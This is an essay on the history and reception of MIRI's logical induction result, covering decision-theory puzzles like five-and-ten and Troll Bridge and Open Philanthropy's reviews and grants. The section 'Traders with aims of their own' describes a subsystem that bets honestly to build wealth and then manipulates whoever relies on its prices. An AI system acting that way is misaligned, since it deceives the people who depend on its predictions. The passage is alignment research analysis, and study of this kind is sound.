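The 2014 agenda gives some support to this view of the main question. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what it means for such reasoning to be "reliable and trustworthy", and they thought that gradually improving one's probabilities for logical sentences was a small version of the whole problem. But they wanted the answer because they expected theories of counterfactuals and of naturalized induction to need it. An account of good guessing that nobody could use to build a decision-maker would answer their question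 but leave much of their purpose unmet.

Garrabrant and colleagues called their result "a partial solution" and said that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning. The two technical problems from 2014 are a fair test of how large that portion is.

### The two problems of 2014

"Impossible possibilities" asked how a reasoner with limited time can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories. Logical induction answers this with daily prices that a program can compute and that converge to such a distribution. The prices also come to follow logical patterns before the proofs are found, which is more than the question required. But the prices on a particular day need not be a probability distribution over anything, and we can't say how close they are to the final ones.

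"Logical priors" asked for a satisfactory set of starting weights that a bounded reasoner can approximate. Logical induction made some progress towards this by showing that many attractive properties can hold together, including that every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets nonzero probability. But logical induction did not single out a best prior. Two logical inductors with different lists of traders can permanently assign different probabilities to a sentence that the axioms leave undecided, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer either. The final prices are also not a prior in the usual sense, because a Bayesian starts with a prior and revises it as evidence comes in, whereas a logical inductor would have to run forever to reach its final prices.

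The criterion also sets a minimum standard for reasoners but gives no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this as a gap, along with the theory's lack of useful estimates of how much computation a task needs.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed four goals that their method did not fully meet, including efficiency, the ability to concentrate on a chosen question, and a proper solution to the problem of old evidence. A logical inductor offers a weak solution to the last of these, since it gets better at finding patterns in data it has already seen. But the hard part of explaining Mercury's orbit was inventing general relativity, and a logical inductor produces theories only by trying every quick method of finding patterns.

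The last goal was to give sensible answers to questions about impossible situations. In 1993 a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, a logician can only say that everything would follow from its being false, including 1=2. A logical inductor probably gives reasonable answers to such questions before it has the proof, but no theorem guarantees this. Once the probability it assigns to the theorem being false has gone to 0, nothing constrains its answers about what would follow. This gap matters because an agent has to answer questions of this kind whenever it makes a choice.

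### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Suppose an agent wants only money and can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. Every day it uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it would get by taking each bill, and takes the one with the higher estimate. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out that this approach fails as a way of learning to take the 10.

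The inductor's estimate for an action depends on a ratio of two prices. Let T be the sentence "the agent takes the 10 today" and G the sentence "the agent takes the 10 today and gets 10 dollars". The probability of getting 10 dollars, given that the agent takes the 10, is

P(G) / P(T).

Suppose the prices are 0.00001 for G and 0.001 for T. The ratio is 1 per cent, so the agent expects 10 cents from the 10-dollar bill (if the only alternative is getting nothing) and takes the 5. T and G are then both false, and both prices were within a tenth of a cent of the truth. Prices of 0.00099 for G and 0.001 for T would have been about as accurate, but the ratio would have been 99 per cent and the agent would have expected $9.90. As the agent keeps taking the 5, both prices can fall towards 0 while the ratio stays at 1 per cent.

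A trader who knows better can't profit by correcting the mistake while the agent keeps taking the 5. It can bet that taking the 10 would bring 10 dollars, but every day that the agent takes the 5, the bet is cancelled and all stakes are returned. In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the wealth and offers to bet heavily that taking the 10 would bring nothing. Its bets about the 5 are accurate and its bets about the 10 never count, so it never loses its wealth. The agent keeps taking the 5 because of this false belief, so it never collects the evidence that would refute it.

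A simple fix for this case is to require the prices to follow the logical connectives exactly and to equal 1 for everything already proved. This works because it is easy to prove that taking the 10 brings 10 dollars. It doesn't help an agent that can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalise from experience, which is the kind of agent that needs a logical inductor.

A more general fix is to make the agent explore by taking any action to which the inductor gives less than a 1 per cent chance. The bets about the 10 now sometimes count, so the wealthy trader loses money and the agent learns to take the 10 on about 99 per cent of days. But the rule also forces an agent to try disastrous actions now and then. It can also mislead the agent, because taking an action by surprise may have different results from taking it as a matter of policy.

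Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of $100 times the probability the inductor assigned to it taking the 5. An agent that takes the 5 on 99 per cent of days usually gets $5 + $99 = $104, and one that takes the 10 on 99 per cent of days usually gets $10 + $1 = $11. But the inductor makes its prediction before the agent chooses, so an unexpected choice doesn't change that day's bonus. When the agent explores, it therefore finds that the 10 is always worth $5 more. It learns to take the 10 and ends up with about $11 a day.

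*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more familiar example, in which someone applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might profit from a single unpredictable theft, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but would not get the job if they were disposed to steal. The applicant would learn little about the effects of that disposition from experience of single thefts.

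### Proofs that defeat themselves

The agent in these examples lacks a theory of logical counterfactuals, meaning a theory of what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Soares and Fallenstein had posed this as a separate problem in 2014, using an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Neither player can physically affect the other, so ordinary causal reasoning leads to betrayal. But the two programs must do the same thing, so an agent considering cooperation should suppose that its copy cooperates too. It is much less clear what the agent should suppose if its opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or behaves the same way only 98 per cent of the time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) named logical counterfactuals as one of two recent ideas that might lead to a better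 decision theory.

The difficulty remains when the agent works with proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by searching for a proof that one brings more than the other. If it finds a proof favouring the $5, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5. This follows from Löb's theorem: if the axioms prove that a proof of P would make P true, then they prove P. Here P is the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

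1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. The agent eventually finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets 5 dollars.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So a proof of P would make P true. The axioms can prove this, and by Löb's theorem they also prove P.

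One defence is a "chicken rule", by which the agent immediately does anything that it has proved it will not do. If the axioms are consistent, it then can't prove in advance what it won't do, and this argument fails. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, which Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, in which agents of this type go wrong in another way. An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, at a cost of 10 points, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, that means crossing when the axioms the agent reasons with are inconsistent. The agent looks for a proof of what each action brings and takes the best action. It then reasons as follows:

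1. Suppose that I cross, and that there is a proof that crossing brings −10.
2. I cross only if I have also proved that crossing brings something better.
3. The axioms would then prove two different payoffs for something I really do, so they would be inconsistent.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10.
5. So a proof that crossing brings −10 would make it true, and by Löb's theorem crossing brings −10.

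The agent refuses to cross the bridge. This is excusable in an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, but less so in one that weighs probabilities. In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent crosses if it expects to gain by it or if it had assigned crossing a probability of 0, and the troll blows up the bridge only in the second case. The agent again becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion took away only 0.000001 points, so it isn't weighing a small risk against a large gain.

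According to Demski, an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the proof and stops. *Troll Bridge* leaves out the details of this case. Demski had mentioned the argument in an earlier discussion, and *Passing Troll Bridge* had responded that it looked sketchy and that some such agents might get across. The argument works only if the agent fully accepts a proof once it has one. Traders enforce this in a standard logical inductor, because they can profit without risk by betting on a proved sentence, but a reasoner that follows proofs more loosely may escape the argument. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski looked for a stronger solution, in which the agent crosses while still giving probability 1 to everything it has proved.

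One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because crossing would mean that it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski compared the agent to a chess player, who should work out where a move leads before deciding that only a fool would make it. Otherwise, a good move may look foolish just because the player never makes it. He added that such trolls were not among his main worries about AI. He uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals, and at least one had already failed. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that one can recognise the real consequences of a false assumption by how short their proofs are. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refuted this with a puzzle of the same structure.

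### Choosing as if one had not yet done the calculation

An agent sometimes does better by following the policy it would have chosen before learning something. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and does best by being honest. Alice loses p<sup>2</sup> dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents. "Updateless" decision theory, proposed by the programmer Wei Dai, tells Alice to follow the policy that looked best before she saw her card.

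In the logical version of this example, the card is replaced with a far digit of π, which Alice has calculated and Bob has not. An even digit counts as low and an odd digit as high. To keep her secret, Alice has to give weight to the case in which the digit is odd, although she has worked out that it is even. That case is a contradiction, so she again needs a theory of logical counterfactuals. She also needs her earlier probabilities. A Bayesian can always go back to the prior, which already covers every possibility, but a logical inductor has only its old prices. Those from the first days may be nonsense, while those from later days already reflect some of what it has learned, and the theory doesn't specify which day to go back to. Earlier prices also can't account for ideas that the reasoner had not yet thought of.

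*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs (5/10)* explores one way to make earlier beliefs more useful. The earlier reasoner would keep an algorithm, rather than a table of prices, that can answer its future self's questions and spends more time on harder ones. The piece applies this idea to "counterlogical mugging", a decision problem that can depend on whether a digit of π is even or odd.

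### A prior that true statements cannot push around

A Bayesian theory of logical uncertainty would give a reasoner a prior to return to. The simplest proposal is to start with a computable prior over sentences and do a Bayesian update on each theorem as it is proved. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that whoever chooses the order of the theorems can manipulate such a reasoner's probabilities.

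Suppose the reasoner gives a probability of 1/2 both to φ and to F, a false sentence that it hasn't yet recognised as false and that seems unrelated to φ. Because F is false, "F implies φ" is true. Learning this rules out the case in which F is true and φ is false, which had a probability of 1/4, so the probability of φ rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Ten such statements, each using a new falsehood, raise the odds on φ to 1,024 to 1. Twenty true statements of the form "F implies not φ" then reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024. No computable prior can recognise every falsehood in advance, so there are always more to use. According to Demski, a malicious teacher can move the reasoner's beliefs up and down as far and as often as they like using only true statements.

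*An Untrollable Mathematician*, from 2018, presents Eisenstat's way round this. The mathematician treats theorems as coming from a random source and updates on the source having produced a particular statement, not only on the statement being true. Any sentence that doesn't contradict the earlier ones keeps some minimum chance of coming next, so nobody can push its probability arbitrarily close to 0. This shows that a Bayesian treatment is possible, but not that it can match the guarantees of logical induction. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* wrote that malicious teachers can't manipulate logical induction in this way either, and that it was "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty", although it is not exactly Bayesian.

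### Trust in a smarter successor

Beyond logical uncertainty itself, logical induction most clearly helped with Vingean reflection, another part of the 2014 agenda. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent to be able to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons in much the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. In formal logic this leads to inconsistency, by an argument closely related to the one in *Troll Bridge*. A logical inductor avoids the inconsistency because it trusts its later prices as probabilities, not as proofs. MIRI rated its progress on Vingean reflection in 2016 at 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, having predicted 1, and the self-trust theorem probably contributed.

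The theorem leaves much of the problem unsolved. It covers a reasoner's trust in later prices from the same algorithm, but an agent that builds a successor may give it a different design. The theorem is also about beliefs, whereas the original worry was about the successor's actions. Demski and Garrabrant report that the existing results on trusting a successor's actions apply only to limited kinds of agents, such as those that settle for any outcome above a threshold. An agent can also trust its future self too readily and put off a task forever because it can always do it later.

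### Traders with aims of their own

The logical induction algorithm consults every polynomial-time trader, and some of these traders may be agents with goals. Such a trader could bet honestly for years to build up wealth, then use its influence over prices to steer whoever relies on those prices. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a general danger of searching a space rich enough to contain agents, with induction as a special case. In 2018 MIRI put "benign induction", meaning prediction free of this danger, in a new category called subsystem alignment.

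A manipulative trader will lose its money if it bets on false claims that the deductive process soon refutes. But the five-and-ten problem shows how a trader could influence an agent without losing money, by betting falsely only on what would happen if the agent took actions that it then doesn't take. Garrabrant's wealthy trader could do this without having any goal. Nobody has shown that such a trader would gain enough wealth to do this in a real system, but the theorems do not rule it out.

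### Do the leftovers belong to other problems?

Many of the unsolved problems were already classified separately from logical uncertainty before logical induction. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein put logical counterfactuals under decision theory and Vingean reflection under its own heading, so MIRI did not move them later to make logical induction look complete. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents without logical omniscience can run into the five-and-ten problem, so even a perfect theory of logical uncertainty might have left that problem unsolved.

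The best objection is that Garrabrant and colleagues themselves included sensible answers about impossible situations among the things people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They wrote that one might hope a good treatment of logical uncertainty would naturally lead to a good treatment of such questions. Logical induction did not do this, which could be a sign that the theory is still missing something central. It also lacks useful limits on how long learning takes, a way to choose what to think about, and a prior that a reasoner can return to, and these gaps do not clearly belong to any other problem.

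*Embedded Agency* names logical uncertainty as a major open problem in embedded world-models. It describes the problem as how to combine logic with probability, and calls logical induction "an early attempt" at an answer. It also lists logical counterfactuals and logical updatelessness as open problems in decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant released the first version in 2018 and substantially updated it in August 2020, almost four years after the logical induction result.

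Partial success gave MIRI's researchers good reason to turn from probabilities to decisions, and it made the remaining work on logical uncertainty small enough to share a category with other problems. But it does not explain why anyone would leave the problem off a list altogether, since the people who had made the most progress on it still considered it unsolved.

### Later theories

Oesterheld and colleagues start from decisions instead of probabilities. Their agent faces a series of choices, receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each, and states in advance how much it expects. It considers a set of hypotheses, which are quick programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

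- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the sum of (reward − promise) over these tests falls without limit.

Such an agent can't remain stuck in the five-and-ten problem. If the 5 dollars count as a reward of 0.5 and the 10 dollars as 1, one hypothesis always recommends taking the 10 and promises a reward of 1. An agent that always takes the 5 and expects 0.5 must test this hypothesis. Every test brings exactly the promised reward, so the sum of the differences between reward and promise stays at 0, and the agent has no grounds to go on rejecting the hypothesis. From some point on, its own estimate must be 1, and because it may not overestimate, it must take the 10 almost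 all the time. The agent never has to estimate what reward an action it did not take would have brought.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. It learns to value distant binary digits of π at 1/2 if they are as unpredictable as they seem. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

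The theory's agent considers only the reward for its current decision and ignores the effects on later ones. The testing condition also assumes that the agent survives its tests, but a single test could kill it if a hypothesis promises a great reward for a fatal action. These agents also lack the coherent probabilities that were the main achievement of logical induction, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger condition could add them. They conjecture that one could build such agents from logical inductors by adding randomness to their choices, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomise.

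Others have worked on naturalized induction. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a formal theory of it called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy discussed in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022). *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) returns to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff's predictor to choose actions and treats itself as outside the world. The most direct way to put AIXI inside the world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations, but useful guarantees about the resulting actions are hard to find. Other researchers have used this kind of self-prediction to let agents reason about others that run similar algorithms, which makes new forms of cooperation possible. In its ideal form, this work also starts from Solomonoff's prior, so it studies agents that are part of the world while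 still assuming that they know what every program will print.

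## How MIRI and outside reviewers judged the result

People who judged logical induction had to decide whether it was good mathematics and whether it would help anyone align a real AI system. Many of them answered these two questions very differently. The second question matters more here, because a problem belongs on a list of alignment problems only if solving it would help with alignment.

### MIRI's own verdicts

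When MIRI released the paper in September 2016, Soares's hopes for it were mainly theoretical. In MIRI's announcement, he gave it a good chance of opening up questions that had long seemed intractable in metamathematics, decision theory, game theory and the study of programs that reason about themselves. He was only "cautiously optimistic" that it would help with counterfactuals and other problems related to alignment. He also thought the algorithm, like Solomonoff's theory, might have a practical use in suggesting new methods for combining many predictors.

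A month later, MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible. The year before, Soares had named five big open problems there and said that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years:

- reasoning well about logic in the long run
- finding the best decision, given a model of the world and a set of goals
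- learning about a world from inside it
- identifying what an AI's goals refer to
- reasoning about smarter reasoners

He now counted logical induction as serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of them. He didn't say which, but the first was certainly one, and the last was probably another, given the self-trust theorem.

Another questioner asked whether the result had changed MIRI's strategy. Soares replied that it had changed little, partly because "it isn't that big a result". He found it mathematically exciting and thought it answered some old philosophical questions, but he said it was not a tool for aligning AI systems and was not very useful by itself. It mainly made him more confident in MIRI's mathematical intuitions. In February he had said he would lose that confidence if five years passed without a result of this calibre.

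In its 2018 research plan, MIRI published yearly progress scores for its old research categories. A score of 1 meant "limited" progress, 3 meant "modest" and 5 meant "sizable".

| Category | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

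Soares and Garrabrant gave these scores, so Garrabrant was partly grading his own work. They based each score mainly on the year's most important results, which for 2016 must have included logical induction. But they also gave a 5 to 2015, before logical induction existed, so the top score can't mean that a problem was nearly solved. Garrabrant predicted a 3 for 2018.

The scores measure progress on each topic, not its importance to alignment. The lowest scores were for value specification and error tolerance, the two categories most directly about what an AI wants and whether people can correct its mistakes. MIRI was making the most progress on the part of its agenda whose link to alignment was hardest to explain.

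By November 2018 MIRI was describing logical induction more modestly. Soares had written in the 2016 announcement that it closed the gap in Solomonoff's theory. MIRI (2018), a strategy update that Soares endorsed and several MIRI staff helped write, still listed logical induction among MIRI's achievements, but described it as a clue to why people use words like "probably" in mathematics. MIRI called it "not a full answer" to how such reasoning works, but "an interesting hint" that might help in thinking about AI. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, noted in the same update that the result involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She thought MIRI's excitement about it made sense only if one valued becoming less confused about the subject. Demski and Garrabrant still called it an early attempt in 2020.

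### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers read

The best-known outside review took place before the paper came out. Open Philanthropy, which recommends large charitable grants, spent part of 2016 deciding how much money MIRI should get. MIRI sent it five results it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. One was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem-proving program that can reason about its own proofs. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: "Inductive Coherence", logical induction, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, and the paper that introduced EvOp.

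Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) reviewed the first four. None of the outside reviewers saw logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers, and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI risk. Both wrote reviews of it, but Open Philanthropy published only the reviews of the three papers that were already public.

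The four advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. They knew machine learning well and took AI risk seriously, so they were well placed to judge whether MIRI's work would help with real systems. With two co-authors, they had also just published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda based on a different view of what would help.

Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was an exception, and opinions on Kosoy's draft were very mixed. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. Logical induction was one of the five results under discussion, but these judgments were not about it. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy said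 it would remain very unsure about that until it could examine a written version.

Most of the advisers did not think solving the problems on the 2014 agenda would be crucial to reducing risks from AI. Some thought solutions would be valuable but hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Unlike the criticism of the papers' quality, this objection applied to the whole line of research, so a better theorem about logical uncertainty would not have answered it.

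Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but had too many doubts about the research. It still recommended the smaller grant, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. Christiano, who had thought about such questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

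### Which criticisms also apply to logical induction?

Many of the criticisms in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) concerned how easy the results were. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results of the EvOp paper in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct proof. This reviewer also pointed out gaps in MIRI's proof. Jessica Taylor later posted clarifications.

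The second reviewer also asked why the paper didn't use a standard method, which gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially as its errors add up. Soares replied that this method fails on the paper's example of repeated bets on a single coin toss.

"Inductive Coherence" is the more useful comparison because reviewers asked questions about it that also apply to logical induction. One outside reviewer could not see why its particular properties were the right ones to want. Logical induction does much better here because its many properties all follow from one independently motivated criterion. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms do not. For logical induction, the far digits of π are such an example, if they are as unpredictable as they seem.

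Other objections still apply:

- The first reviewer pointed out that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time, so that each further step multiplies the exponent itself. Logical induction is no more practical.
- The same reviewer suspected that no program could tell how close the algorithm's current probability for a sentence was to its final one. Garrabrant and colleagues proved essentially this about logical inductors.
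- The reviewer also asked whether the final probabilities of sentences that the axioms can't settle correspond to any useful kind of uncertainty. Logical induction doesn't settle this either, since two logical inductors can disagree about such a sentence forever.

Logical induction therefore answered several criticisms of the quality of MIRI's theory, but it left the main practical objections standing.

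One of Open Philanthropy's advisers, who looked specifically at safety, agreed that a powerful AI system with a pathology in its reasoning could be extremely dangerous, although that seemed an unlikely way for things to go wrong. But the adviser argued that "Inductive Coherence" was about how strong a reasoner eventually becomes, not whether it is safe. A system may miss a whole class of patterns and still be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure about what it can't prove. Even a system that meets the paper's standard may be dangerous when its computing power is limited, because the standard allows it to be certain of something false for a while.

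The adviser preferred research on faults in methods already in use. For example, Q-learning, a common way of training a system to choose actions, tends to overestimate how good situations are. In a system that reasons, this bias could become general overconfidence. Researchers had developed a corrected version, double Q-learning, and shown that it also improved the performance of modern systems.

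This argument applies almost unchanged to logical induction. The logical induction criterion allows any price on any day chosen in advance, so meeting it doesn't show that a particular system is reasoning safely today. The adviser did find the difficulty of reconciling MIRI's two notions of good reasoning more interesting than the paper itself, and could imagine it leading to something more exciting. Logical induction reconciled the two notions, so this adviser might have rated its quality more highly, but the argument about safety would still have applied.

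### What Soares conceded and what he disputed

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, accepted much of the criticism of the papers' quality and agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the EvOp paper was very compelling alone. MIRI had been interested in them as a pair because they were so hard to combine. He called one of the harshest reviews of the EvOp paper "quite good" and agreed with almost all of it.

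He mostly disagreed with the advisers about usefulness. He accepted that double Q-learning was the sort of research people should do, but thought the machine learning community would do it without MIRI. He also agreed that, by default, people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But he thought aligning such systems without that understanding would be much harder than the advisers expected. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

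Soares gave a more specific reason for working on logical uncertainty. Let q be an action that an AI could take, written as a number, and let f(q) measure how good the universe will be if the AI takes that action. The AI has to find a q for which f(q) is large. Even if f is completely defined, the AI can't calculate f(q) for every action, so it has to guess what follows from a definition it already has. On this view, the whole problem of AI is a problem of logical uncertainty. Defining f requires decision theory, which has to specify what "if the AI takes that action" means.

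Soares's argument is a good one for treating logical uncertainty as central to AI, but a weaker one for treating it as central to alignment. An AI trying to fill the universe with staples would face the same problem with a different function f. The argument starts from an f that already measures how good the universe is, whereas much of the difficulty of alignment lies in getting a system to pursue such a function at all. Some readers had made a similar objection to the 2014 agenda, and Soares doesn't answer it here.

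Soares had also sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews began. He predicted a 20 per cent chance that outside reviewers would judge "Inductive Coherence" good and a 60 per cent chance that they would find it "meh". He gave the EvOp paper an 8 per cent chance of being judged good. These predictions held up well, although he had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

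Yudkowsky had also sent comments in advance. He expected any technique usable in a safe AI to have a core so simple that reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. If one of MIRI's solutions looked hard, he took that as a sign that MIRI was still struggling with a confusing subject.

If Yudkowsky was right, the complaint that a graduate student could have derived the results is little evidence against their value. But his standard makes it hard for outsiders to tell important simple ideas from unimportant ones. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that expectation was right, the reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, but MIRI needed another way to show that its work was good.

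### A bet on the next review

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found this hard to accept, arguing in October 2016 that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI about as fair a hearing as it could hope for. Dewey alone had spent around 100 hours trying to understand its research, and both he and Christiano had worked with MIRI before. If they remained unconvinced, the critic thought the simplest explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. The critic was less worried about the first possibility, because it made sense for AI safety researchers to try unusual approaches.

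The critic bet Carl Shulman, another member of the forum, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. The loser would give the money to a charity of the winner's choice. The critic conceded that logical induction might settle the matter if it became as successful as MIRI seemed to hope.

Soares blamed much of the disagreement on poor communication, including his own. When asked which specific failure would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, he had tried to answer instead of saying at once that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. He had also assumed that Dewey understood certain ideas as he did, but a later write-up showed that Dewey had taken them quite differently. The miscommunication explains why the discussions took so long, but it doesn't show which side was right about the research.

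### How Dewey arrived at 10 per cent

In 2017, before Open Philanthropy's next grant, Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent designs, the part of the agenda that included logical uncertainty. He agreed with much of MIRI's case. He found existing theories such as Solomonoff's unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave. He also thought people should be very worried about building advanced AI without a description of how it worked that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that this research would produce such a description.

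Dewey first asked whether the theory would apply to advanced AI at all, and put the chance at roughly 25 per cent. MIRI was looking for complete axiomatic descriptions of good reasoning. Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to fix a problem in a real AI system or to design a system that avoided one. Someone might be able to describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but the two are so different in practice that the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or might fail. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, was a useful source of inspiration. He thought work on logical uncertainty might play a similar role, though this was a much weaker claim than MIRI's.

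Dewey's second doubt was that few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI's proposals about corrigibility and about teaching AI systems human values had attracted researchers elsewhere, including at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, so academics were not simply ignoring everything from MIRI. He admitted that a lack of supporters can mislead, since he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. Given both doubts, he estimated a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming they did little other alignment research.

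Finally, he compared MIRI's research with the alternatives, and was particularly hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If every step in a system's reasoning has to be one that people would endorse, the system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of such steps. He was about 75 per cent confident that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's. If it worked, MIRI's research would add little, so he lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent.

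These figures are judgments, not calculations, and Dewey expected parts of his assessment to prove mistaken. They also apply to a whole programme. He mentioned logical uncertainty separately, as one of the topics that might be needed to make the alternative reliable, but he thought this unlikely. Even so, he considered a 10 per cent chance high enough to justify some funding, because few other people would do the work. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for it.

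Soares replied that MIRI had no particular disaster in mind when it worked on logical uncertainty, and he gave much the same general argument as in 2014. Neither the 100 hours of study nor logical induction had produced a more specific link between logical uncertainty and an AI catastrophe.

### The second grant

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant and a little below the yearly amount Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. The critic conceded the bet, and Shulman had the $1,000 sent to MIRI.

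Logical induction was the main reason for the change. Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of it from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. A lesser reason was that it had since made several other AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement.

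A single review is not much evidence, and Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer or publish the review. It said it would not normally make such a large grant to a laboratory based on one positive review alone. But it had struggled to judge the technical quality of MIRI's research, and the reviewer was an expert who could judge it and thought highly of it.

The review did less to change Open Philanthropy's view of whether MIRI's research was useful. Open Philanthropy said that the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research's value, though it now found more convincing the claim that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Someone could agree with that claim and still accept Dewey's 10 per cent. The critic's defeat therefore shows that Open Philanthropy had come to think better of MIRI, but not that its advisers had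 come to see logical uncertainty as an important part of alignment.

### Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists

Academics who discussed the paper were mostly interested in its ideas about reasoning. In its October newsletter, MIRI (2016) pointed readers to discussions on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, and on *The n-Category Café*, a blog popular with mathematicians. According to MIRI's staff, Aaronson considered the result important and theoretically interesting. Before the reviews, Soares had predicted that someone like Aaronson would be at least a little excited by the two earlier papers if he saw them together.

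Yuan, who wrote the post on *The n-Category Café*, was also enthusiastic. He hoped that logical induction would help explain the informal probabilistic arguments that mathematicians use, such as the argument by John Conway and a colleague that there are probably no undiscovered Fermat primes. Yuan had once been an unpaid intern at MIRI, so he was not a wholly independent judge.

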